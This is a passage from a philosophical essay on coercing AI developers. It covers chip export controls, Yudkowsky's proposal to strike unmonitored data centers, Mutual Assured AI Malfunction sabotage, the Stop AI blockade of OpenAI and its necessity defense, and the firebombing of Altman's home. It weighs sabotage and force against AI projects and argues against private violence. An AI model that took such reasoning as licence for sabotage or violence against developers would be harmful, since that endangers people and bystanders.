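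Other measures this year have tightened the controls. In May the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license even for offices and data centers elsewhere. In November the bureau extended the controls to companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on November 19 and requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers there.

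The United States also restricts sales to foreign firms that it puts on a list. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule extending some of these restrictions to the firms' affiliates. The rule is suspended until November 9, 2026, unless the suspension is extended.

### Reducing the danger or winning the race

The January rule's stated aims are to maintain American "technological superiority" and secure the benefits of leading in AI. The November announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites threats to national security. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the ban on the best chips as an attempt to keep an edge over China. These are mostly reasons to want China behind in AI, and they would apply even if AI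 posed no risk of catastrophe.

The details of the rules fit that aim. The January rule limits sales of a given chip to China to half the number that American users receive, so the limit rises as Americans get more chips. A limit designed to reduce the danger would not rise because Americans were racing faster. The exemption for American buyers in Malaysia makes sense if the worry is that chips will end up in China, but it does not restrict what those buyers train on them.

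Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an earlier rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, as an effort to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

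A sanction meant to win the race can still make people safer. If A is more careful than B and uses its lead to slow down, holding B back may lower the risk for everyone, including B's own country. Pattison thinks that intentions matter only instrumentally, so on his view a good result would count in the sanction's favor whatever the government imposing it wanted. But intentions help to predict the result, because a government that wants to win is less likely to spend its lead on safety. The conditions for lifting a sanction are a good test of its aim. It is aimed at the danger if B could get it lifted by stopping dangerous training and admitting inspectors, and at B itself if nothing short of falling permanently behind would be enough.

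### Can a racing state coerce its rival?

Two boys are dropping bricks from a bridge onto a busy road, and one grabs the other's arm to stop him. This makes the drivers below safer, and the boy being held can hardly claim a right to drop bricks, but the boy holding him could have started by putting down his own.

A government that sanctions B while encouraging A is in much the same position. Philosophers usually discuss this as a problem of hypocrisy. Hecht reports Fabre's example of French governments in the 1990s, which asked for democratic reforms in return for aid while selling weapons to dictators. Fabre thinks such states don't always lose their standing to condemn others. Pattison agrees, saying in an interview with Krzyzaniak (2018), *The Alternatives to War*, that states with poor human rights records should still criticize abuses elsewhere because upholding the norms is important.

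Stopping B depends even less on clean hands than criticizing it does. The rights at stake belong to the people in danger, who keep their claim to protection even when their protector is also endangering them. *Injustice and the Right to Punish* (Duus-Otterström and Kelly 2025) holds that a state that treats some of its citizens unjustly keeps some right to punish when this is needed to protect people's rights, but that only reforming the state can resolve the moral tension. By the same reasoning, a racing state may withhold chips from B, but it has a much weaker claim to put B's directors on trial for racing.

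A's government will find it harder to show that sanctions are necessary than to answer the charge of hypocrisy. Unlike any outsider, it can offer to stop A if B stops too. A joint stop would avert far more danger than stopping B alone, and the offer would provoke B's government less than sanctions would. A state that imposes sanctions without ever making this offer hasn't shown that it needs them. B's government should make the same offer. If neither does, each may have a good case for restricting the other's developers but a poor case for complaining when its own are restricted.

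Countries that supply the AI race but don't compete in it are better placed. The Associated Press reports that bills in the US Senate would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Fabre defends *secondary sanctions*, which penalize foreigners for trading with the target, because she thinks human rights can override a country's control over its own companies. Her argument would support pressuring these allies if that were needed to protect people from a catastrophe, but not if the aim were to preserve an American lead. A supplier worried about catastrophe would have as much reason to restrict sales for dangerous training in America as in China.

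### Sanctions that strengthen the excuse

B's directors say they can't stop because A would win and A's country would dominate theirs. Sanctions designed to keep B behind give them good reason to believe this. Their government may respond by starting a crash program, hiding the work from inspectors and telling B to skip safety tests to make up for having fewer chips.

Suppose sanctions provoke such a program with probability *k*, raising the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%, and otherwise stop B, lowering the chance to 8%. The overall chance, in percent, is 12*k* + 8(1 − *k*), or 8 + 4*k*. This exceeds 10% if *k* is greater than one half, so sanctions make everyone less safe if they are more likely than not to provoke a crash program.

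They also affect what A's government may do next. On McMahan's account, the stronger the excuse B's directors have, the less harm they are liable to, and A's government would have helped to create that excuse. It would be odd if a state could frighten its rival into racing and then use the racing to justify harsher force. But the rest of the public did nothing to frighten B, and its claim to protection from B is as strong as before.

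A sanction tied to a joint limit avoids most of this trouble. If A's government says it will lift the ban when both countries accept the same inspections, B can escape both the sanction and the threat from A by accepting them. Pattison also favors offering rewards. He concedes that states might misbehave to be rewarded for stopping, but thinks the risk is worth taking if the overall effect is good. Chips for hospitals and universities, sold under inspection, would be a suitable reward because they would also repair some of the harm that sanctions do to people who aren't building AI.

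### Yudkowsky's treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, wants governments to ban its development worldwide. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes collecting the specialized chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centers, under international supervision. A national ban wouldn't be enough, he argues, since an AI built in Iceland could kill people anywhere. If a country built an unmonitored data center and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He rules out nuclear ones. (His objections to *unlawful* violence are a separate matter.)

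The treaty would largely solve the problems of standing and pressure. Its members would have stopped their own developers, and a country that joined would no longer need to fear that a rival was about to win. A country that refused could hardly plead that the others left it no choice. Its leaders would be liable because they were endangering everyone, even though their country had not agreed to the treaty's penalties. The treaty would give them fair warning. Yudkowsky wants the force to be predictable so that anyone who wishes to avoid it can.

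Warning also matters for the people inside the building. A technician at a North Korean site might work there because his family would be sent to a prison camp if he refused. He would be under duress in the ordinary sense, much more clearly than any AI executive. The night watchman may not even know what the machines are for. Necessity requires the attackers to try cutting off the site's supplies or disabling its equipment first, if that has a reasonable chance of working. If they must bomb the site, they should announce when, so that the staff can leave.

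Retaliation could endanger more people than the staff. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, would retaliate with them. He doubts that it would, because the result would be disastrous for North Korea, and he thinks the world shouldn't let fear of a nuclear response protect a project that threatens all life on Earth. McMahan gives this kind of risk more weight. In *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, he says that proportionality demands the most careful attention to nuclear escalation, and that this may forbid even Ukraine, a victim of aggression, from pursuing some of its just goals.

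The table shows how much the target matters. It assumes that a rogue data center adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies, that a strike would permanently remove this added risk, and that the strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. It also assumes that the war would kill 20 million people if the target were a small nuclear power and two billion if it were a great one.

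| Target of the strike | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths from war |
|---|---|---|
| Small power, and the site is certainly dangerous | 80 million | 1 million |
| Small power, with a 10% chance that the site is dangerous | 8 million | 1 million |
| Great power, and the site is certainly dangerous | 80 million | 100 million |

The first strike looks proportionate and the last does not. The middle one saves eight lives for each life lost, a better ratio than in the trolley case but a worse one than in the case of McMahan's bombers. It would be wrong to launch it before trying to find out more. If the target could rebuild within a year, all the figures for deaths averted would be much too high.

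So Yudkowsky's proposal is easier to defend as a way of enforcing an agreement among the great powers than as a license for one of them to bomb another. He intends it that way and imagines the United States and China jointly warning North Korea. International law is a further obstacle, since it generally permits force only in response to an armed attack or with the approval of the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

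Critics also ask how inspectors would find a hidden site, particularly if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. They also ask whether enforcement would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers the second question by pointing to nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting them, yet governments greatly slowed their spread for decades without one. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because several countries did get the bomb, and on Yudkowsky's view a single superhuman AI would be enough to kill everyone.

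Even with good inspectors, states may use force by mistake. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. A treaty can reduce this risk by banning all large unmonitored sites, so that its members needn't guess what the machines are for, but they could still misjudge a government that was hiding something else. Yudkowsky wants the threat of force stated bluntly because, on one historical view, Hitler read Britain's polite warnings over Poland as conciliatory. Blunt warnings would help, but a leader who thinks his enemies are bluffing can misread those too.

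### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a way for rival powers to restrain each other without first agreeing to stop. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought dominance through superhuman AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. The threat of sabotage would give each state reason not to try. The paper suggests keeping the arrangement stable by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centers far from cities and giving rivals more insight into each other's projects.

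The milder steps are easier to justify as proportionate. Corrupting a training run would set B back by months and need not injure anybody, so it does much less harm than even a successful airstrike. But the attack must affect only the project. If the data center also hosts a hospital's records, shutting it down could kill patients who have nothing to do with the race.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before a rival succeeds, and there may be no visible moment when ordinary research turns into a bid for dominance, so a state may act too late or attack a harmless project. Critics of the scheme worry that this uncertainty would push nervous governments to strike early, and that the threat would encourage developers to bury, disperse or conceal their computers, which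 would make errors more likely. If the target mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war, a step chosen because it was mild could lead to the worst outcome in the table.

The scheme also lets a state sabotage its rival while continuing to race. Necessity counts against this for the same reason it counts against sanctions without an offer. But a credible threat of sabotage weakens both sides' excuse for racing. A government that can reliably disable B's project doesn't need to build superhuman AI to keep B's country from dominating it. It could stop A, monitor B and hold sabotage in reserve, so it could no longer say that it had to race.

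## Civil disobedience at AI companies

Citizens who think their governments are doing too little about AI can turn to *civil disobedience*, which is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political or moral cause, such as chaining a company's doors shut. Protesters who are prosecuted often plead the necessity defense, saying that they had to break the law to prevent something worse. Developers racing to build AI make a similar argument when they explain why they can't stop.

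### The chained doors at OpenAI

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent, worldwide ban on AI development. On February 22, 2025, some of its members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, called this an "act of civil disobedience." Guido Reichstadter, who fastened the chain, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. The offices were closed that day, a Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

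OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* says that police officers told the protesters they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for some 40 years, faced charges along with Reichstadter and Kirchner. All three readily admitted blocking the door and wanted a trial so that a jury would hear about the risk of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defense team served a subpoena on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Altman had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", and the defense wanted him to testify about the danger. The court quashed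 the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed a necessity defense, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's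 headquarters. She went to jail in August. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes her as the first person believed to have been jailed for protesting against AI development.

Public accounts don't make clear whether the jury could have acquitted her on grounds of necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, so the jurors probably heard something about the danger. *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that her fear did not persuade them that breaking the law was justified. But neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions a ruling on the defense. A judge can let an expert testify about what a defendant believed and why, but refuse to tell the jury that necessity is a defense. So the jurors may have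 weighed the danger and rejected her defense, or they may only have decided whether she blocked the door.

On August 10, 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that after two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The students' signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", and one organizer talked about jobs, drinking water and elections rather than extinction.

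### Why protesters rarely win on necessity

California's standard jury instruction on necessity lists six things a defendant must prove, each as more likely than not. A judge need not let the jury consider the defense unless there is substantial evidence for all six.

| What the defendant must prove | The Saturday blockade |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | She feared extinction within a few years, but nothing was about to happen that day |
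| She had no adequate legal alternative | She could have moved to the sidewalk or lobbied lawmakers |
| She didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Easy to show, since the office was closed |
| She actually believed that her act was necessary to prevent the harm | Arguable, since the group also wanted publicity |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Many experts share her fear, but few would expect a chain on a door to help |
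| She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency | Easy to show, since she doesn't build AI |

A California appeals court applied these ideas to animal-rights activists on April 30, 2026, in *People v. Hsiung*. The defendant, a co-founder of Direct Action Everywhere, had led activists onto a chicken farm and a duck farm in Sonoma County. The court held that he had no necessity defense. Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that the activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian and trained their members well beforehand, which undermined the claim that they were responding to an emergency. California also lets private citizens file complaints that can lead to official action against animal cruelty, and there was no evidence that the defendant had tried this.

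The same appellate district covers San Francisco, and the decision came only weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction. Stop AI had been blocking OpenAI's doors since the previous October, so a prosecutor could easily argue that its members had planned ahead too.

Planning is weak evidence against an emergency. A man trapped in a cave is still in danger even if rescuers spend three days planning how to reach him. Planning does suggest that people had time to try something lawful. Kaufmyn had a better case on this point than the animal activists, because in February 2025 no agency had the job of hearing complaints about dangerous training runs and stopping them, which left her only slow, political alternatives.

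In federal courts in the western states, protesters can't justify breaking the law by arguing that legal remedies are too slow. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had entered a tax office in Tucson, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the walls. They argued that they were trying to prevent bloodshed there. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that necessity is never a defense to *indirect* civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they are protesting. The court reasoned mainly that a lawful government policy can't count as a legal harm, that obstructing a tax office doesn't stop a war because somebody else would still have to change the policy, and that people can always petition Congress.

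The third reason is harsh, because if petitioning counts as an adequate alternative however unlikely it is to work, no protester can ever show that she lacked one. The moral requirement of defensive necessity is more generous, since it considers how likely the milder method is to succeed. The court's point about causes is much stronger, and the judges illustrated it with a contrasting example. If a city ordered workers to put a suspected carcinogen into the drinking water, people who physically blocked the delivery would be engaged in *direct* disobedience, because they would be keeping the substance out of the water.

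*Schoon* doesn't bind California courts, but it is a useful test for Stop AI. Stop AI's protesters went to the company they feared, whereas the *Schoon* defendants protested at a tax office in Tucson that had little to do with the war in El Salvador. But Stop AI didn't block anything comparable to the delivery of the poison. OpenAI's models run in data centers, and they would have kept running that Saturday even if nobody had come through the front door.

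Kaufmyn's cause is also legally weaker because training a frontier model is lawful. In Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing*, the law professor Michael Dorf says he can imagine a judge allowing a necessity defense for activists who expose *illegal* cruelty to animals, but finds this harder to imagine when the farm is following the industry's normal, lawful practice. He thinks a protester against lawful practices must expect to go to prison unless she can count on jurors to acquit her in defiance of the law.

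*Hsiung* did leave protesters one possible defense. The court reversed two of the convictions because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the defendant honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made his trespass legal. That mistake can be a defense to crimes that require a specific intent, such as trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, but not to simply refusing to leave. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing with that intent, among other crimes. The activists in *Hsiung* had lawyers' opinions to support their belief. A sincere fear of AI wouldn't be enough by itself, because the mistake has to be about the law.

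### Blockades that persuade

A court's refusal to acquit doesn't settle whether a blockade was wrong. The best-known moral defense of civil disobedience is in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the political philosopher John Rawls describes it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or the government's policies. The protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they show their respect for the legal system in general by acting openly and accepting the penalty. Rawls thinks this can be justified in a nearly just society when the injustice is serious and clear and the protesters have already tried normal political appeals in good faith.

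Kaufmyn fits much of this description. She acted in full view, waited for the police and said before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. It is less obvious that she was protesting a *clear* injustice. Rawls had in mind wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote, and he would leave disputed questions of economic policy to ordinary politics. Well-informed people still disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. But even people who disagree about the size of the risk can see something unjust in a company imposing it without asking anyone. Kaufmyn made this kind of complaint from jail when she said that company bosses know the risk "and they're doing it anyway".

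Kimberley Brownlee sets less demanding conditions for civil disobedience than Rawls does. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), she argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience if they act on sincere moral convictions. She judges sincerity partly by whether people are willing to communicate their convictions to others and bear the consequences. On her view, people can have this right even if they are wrong about the danger, just as a right to free speech covers mistaken speakers. She also thinks the law should offer people who act on such convictions a necessity defense.

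On either account, the empty building doesn't count against the protest, because chaining a door on a Saturday let the protesters make their point while doing OpenAI very little harm. The police's offer of the sidewalk is the bigger problem, because the protesters could have lawfully said the same thing a few feet away.

Their best answer is that hardly anyone listens to people on sidewalks. On the day Kaufmyn's trial was due to start, about 20 members of Stop AI held a lawful press conference at City Hall, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. When she went to jail, journalists as far away as Israel covered it. Dorf calls this "winning by losing" because, for a group that mainly wants publicity, a conviction isn't much worse than an acquittal. Waging Nonviolence (2025) suggests that an AI safety movement could learn from Extinction Rebellion,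 whose disruption of central London in 2019 helped push Parliament to adopt the language of a "climate emergency".

Publicity can also put people off. In the two-firm example, a blockade that raised the probability of a joint stop by one in a million would avert 640 expected deaths, and one that irritated enough voters to lower it by the same amount would add as many. Nobody can measure changes that small, so they are a poor basis for defending or condemning a protest. This is one reason to judge persuasive disobedience mainly as Rawls and Brownlee do, by whether the protesters had a serious grievance and treated other people decently.

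A hunger strike is still persuasion, though the most extreme form of it, because the striker doesn't block anyone's way. Reichstadter went 30 days without food outside Anthropic in 2025, demanding that Dario Amodei meet him, and got no reply. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of another strike there on December 2, 2026. Neither strike can be described as physically defending anyone, because the company can keep working while the striker starves.

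### Blockades that protect

David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, defended direct action in different terms at the City Hall press conference. He said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and that people are being told to lie down and take it. Someone who pushes away a gun held to her head is protecting herself, not trying to change public opinion, and she has no duty to accept jail afterward. If this comparison holds, the protesters are acting in self-defense and defense of others, and their case rests on the directors' liability.

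A defender may use force only if it helps to avert the threat. Chaining the door of a closed office did not make anyone safer, so it wasn't self-defense, just as locking a gunman's car isn't self-defense when he is standing in front of his victim.

Suppose again that the danger from firm A builds up evenly over ten years, so that each day of its work adds about 44,000 expected deaths. If a more effective blockade stopped all of A's work for one day, and A never made up the lost time, the benefit would far outweigh the inconvenience to A's staff. In practice, though, the engineers would work from home. And in the variant where B is the more careless firm, slowing A down for long enough could make everyone less safe.

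The two defenses therefore support opposite tactics. A protester who wants to persuade people has reason to choose a visible place and do little damage, while one who wants to protect people directly has reason to target something the dangerous work can't do without, such as a data center's power supply. She has no particular reason to be seen or to wait for the police. Such an attack would be sabotage, and it could endanger bystanders just as sabotage by a state could.

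In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that *uncivil* disobedience, which may be covert, evasive, offensive or even violent, can sometimes be justified. She thinks the usual reasons for obeying the law can also be reasons for breaking it, including the Samaritan duty to help people in serious danger when we can do so without unreasonable risk or burden to ourselves. That duty seems relevant if AI endangers everyone. But Delmas also expects resisters to respect other people's basic interests, including life and bodily safety. The Samaritan duty also applies only to people who are able to help. Someone who can't swim, for example, has no duty to jump in after a drowning child and may get in the lifeguard's way.

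Her argument therefore allows a wider choice of methods, but anyone using one must still show that it works. Secret sabotage that only delayed one firm by a week would be hard to defend as rescue, and its secrecy would make it a poor way to persuade anyone.

### Two pleas of having no choice

Kaufmyn told reporters before her trial that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, and asked the reporters what they would do. A racing developer could ask the same question about a reckless rival or an authoritarian government. Both Kaufmyn and the developer say that circumstances left them no decent alternative to doing something they would normally have no right to do.

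It would be inconsistent to accept this from one and dismiss it from the other without examining the details. If A's directors must explain why they never proposed to B that both companies stop, Kaufmyn must also explain why she couldn't go to Congress.

The details favor the protester, mostly because of what each of them does to other people. The racer risks eight billion lives to save a company, while the protester inconvenienced a closed office to try to protect those lives. Everyone may die if the racer is wrong, whereas if the protester was wrong about the danger, she did OpenAI little harm beyond prompting a 911 call.

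Kaufmyn also differs from the developers in that she did not contribute to the danger she was protesting. California denies the necessity defense to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency, and each racing firm adds to the pressure on the others. Kaufmyn claimed to be in the right, which a developer who pleads duress does not. Developers who say that their presence in the race protects everyone are making a claim much more like hers. They must then show, as she had trouble doing, that their actions reduce the danger and that nothing milder would.

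The racer may sometimes do better on that last point. A careful firm that holds back a careless one could be lowering the risk by two percentage points, while the Saturday blockade didn't lower it at all. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make up for this difference, because many sincere people are mistaken about what will help.

If the protester has only an excuse, OpenAI may have the chain cut, for the same reason that the public may resist a developer who has only an excuse. If she is justified, some philosophers would say that the company shouldn't interfere. The police can't be expected to settle that question at the scene, and removing a chain harms nobody. A guard who broke a protester's arm to remove it would need a much better reason.

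### Breaking the law where people can vote

In a democracy, people who disagree are supposed to argue, vote and accept the result for the time being. A group that blocks a door because it lost the argument, or hasn't yet won it, takes more than an equal share of power. Patients who believe AI will cure them could likewise chain the doors of a regulator that was slowing it down, and they too would say that lives were at stake. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people have no general *right* to civil disobedience in a liberal state, because the law already protects their right to take part in politics. He allowed that particular acts might still be justified, but they would need a good cause and not just sincerity.

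Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the advocacy group ControlAI, offers some evidence that the normal channels still work. He told Democracy Now!, just after it played Kaufmyn's message from jail, that most people he talks to in Congress haven't heard about these dangers and are often very concerned once they do. He thinks the most useful thing citizens can do is contact their lawmakers. If he is right, the problem in early 2025 was more that few people had told politicians about the dangers than that politicians had refused to listen.

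Protesters reply that telling governments isn't enough. Reichstadter wrote at the end of his hunger strike that the companies flourish under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). The essay *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a familiar pattern in which researchers repeatedly warn of a danger, powerful interests ignore them, and campaigners turn to direct action against the source of the harm. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can buy far more access to politicians than a retired teacher can. But most reformers face richer opponents, and if that alone closed the political channels, most reform movements would have found them closed too.

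The shortage of time is a better argument for civil disobedience. Rawls thought that some cases are so extreme that people needn't try lawful means first. If Kaufmyn was right that extinction might be one to three years away, a lawful campaign that takes ten years would be too slow. However, a blockade meant to persuade people also depends on legislators to act, so it saves time only if it gets them to act sooner.

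People in danger who can't vote in American elections have a different complaint. The farmer in Bolivia bears the same risk as any Californian, but has no say in choosing the Congress that could stop OpenAI. Raz's argument doesn't apply to him, because American law doesn't give him a right to take part in American politics. Kaufmyn can vote, but she could say she was also speaking for people who can't. This strengthens the case for disobedience as persuasion, since somebody ought to put the foreigners' claim to American voters. It gives less support to a blockade meant to protect them directly, because locking a company's doors doesn't help the farmer unless the work inside stops.

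Kaufmyn now seems to put more faith in lawmakers. At the press conference after her sentencing, she said Stop AI was turning from company executives to City Hall, because politicians are "the ones that need to stop those companies". San Francisco's supervisors can't impose a worldwide ban, so she would eventually have to persuade Congress and other governments. A prosecutor would say that persuading lawmakers was the legal alternative she had all along. She could answer that fewer people would be listening if she had never gone to jail.

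## Whether the permission extends to private violence

Kaufmyn sat down outside a locked office and waited for the police. Someone who thinks that AI developers are endangering everyone might ask why resistance should stop there. On most of the theories discussed so far, firm A's directors are liable to some defensive force even if they have a good excuse. If a victim may defend herself, strangers may usually defend her too. The danger is so great that narrow proportionality hardly limits the force defenders may use. The woman in Thomson's meadow doesn't need anyone's permission to fire at the truck, so one might ask why a citizen would need permission to attack an AI executive. Krueger's image of a gun held to everyone's head raises the same question, although he has denounced violence against AI companies.

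Private citizens may not attack AI developers, because a person's liability to harm removes only one of the objections to harming them. An attacker would also have to show that the attack would reduce the danger and spare people who aren't liable, that nothing gentler would work as well, and that he was entitled to decide all this by himself. Some of the arguments against him depend on facts about the AI industry, and others would hold even if those facts changed.

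### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was injured (WTOP, 2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to court filings, his writings warned of "impending extinction" from AI (Newsday, 2026). He faces state charges that carry 19 years to life in prison (Newsday, 2026), as well as federal charges.

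Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that in May the accused man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case a "property crime, at best". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on July 8, the defense said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that point. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

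Pause AI, which organizes lawful protests against AI development, condemned the attack. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect had posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server over about two years but had no role in the group. Stop AI, which also campaigns against AI development, condemned the violence too and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

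In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that Sam Kirchner, a Stop AI founder who had taken part in the blockade, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed him from the group that year. He was still missing the following April.

### Would violence reduce the danger?

Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that private violence can't prevent AI from causing human extinction. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he says, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. Shutting down 5% of AI research, he argues, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

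Racing developers use the same fact to defend themselves, saying that someone else would take their place. This is a questionable excuse, but the prediction is largely right, and that is enough to defeat the case for attacking them.

Delay has some value, but an attack, like a blockade, gains time only if the dangerous work stops, and injuring a director doesn't stop a training run. An attacker is also likely to choose the most famous company, which may not be the most dangerous one, and driving out a more careful firm could make everyone less safe.

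A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other developers, since people want money and prestige but don't want to die violently. This is a better argument than the claim that killing one executive would stop AI. But companies can hire guards, and governments can move the work to protected sites, where the public would have even less control over it. Foreign developers would have little reason to fear attack. Hurting one person to frighten others also means using that person, which Frowe thinks is harder to justify than removing a danger the person poses.

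Violence could also make a joint stop less likely. It would help opponents of regulation portray everyone who worries about AI as dangerous, and it would give governments an excuse to suppress peaceful protest. If officials came to treat AI mainly as a security matter, outside inspection and agreements with other countries would become harder. A joint stop needs the cooperation of legislators, companies and foreign governments, few of whom want to appear to reward violence.

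*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011), the best-known study of nonviolent movements, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. But these campaigns mostly sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, whereas opponents of AI want a change in policy. Movements may also turn to violence when their chances are already poor, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Because the study compares mass campaigns, it provides little direct evidence about a lone attacker.

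Another reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones probably don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. A third reader objected that such research is biased, because violent movements that win can persuade people to forget or excuse the violence, and because few scholars want to publish a paper saying that violence works. Yudkowsky limits his claim mainly to countries with functioning police, which excludes many of the successful revolutions his critics mention.

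The evidence that violence would backfire is therefore weaker than the evidence that it wouldn't work. But an attacker needs a reason to think violence would help, and uncertainty about whether it would backfire doesn't give him one.

### Other ways to stop the race

Violence must also be necessary, and opponents of the AI race can still vote, sue, strike, publish and lobby. They already have a lawsuit and a bill in Congress, and even the head of Anthropic has asked for binding rules. These methods may be too slow, as the protesters at OpenAI feared. But the slowness of Congress isn't enough to make violence necessary, because lawful methods still have some chance of success and violence has almost none.

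Suppose only one researcher could switch on a catastrophic system, so that stopping him would end the danger. Yudkowsky denies that any such person exists. If one did, the police could arrest him or a court could seize his computers without killing him. If the authorities refused to act and he was about to switch the system on, a bystander who wrestled him away from the keyboard would be in much the same position as the woman in the meadow. So the arguments from replacement and peaceful alternatives show that private force is wrong in the actual AI race, where thousands of people are doing the work and no single person can end it, but not that it is wrong in every imaginable case.

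### Families and mistakes

Hours after the attack on his house, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, Fortune (2026) reports. Even on a theory that makes Altman liable, the toddler isn't liable, and neither are the neighbors or the firefighters who would have to enter a burning house. Under wide proportionality, harming them could be justified only as the lesser evil, and an attack that achieves nothing can't be the lesser evil. The number of people endangered varies from attack to attack, but their right not to be harmed doesn't depend on whether violence works.

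A person acting alone is also likely to make mistakes. To justify attacking A's directors, he would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe and how much A adds to it, predict what B would do, and decide whether A was right to think it was making the world safer. A regulator can find these questions hard too, but it can demand documents, hear A's side and consult people who disagree. A court can also correct a regulator's mistakes later, whereas a killing is irreversible.

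### Leaving enforcement to the state

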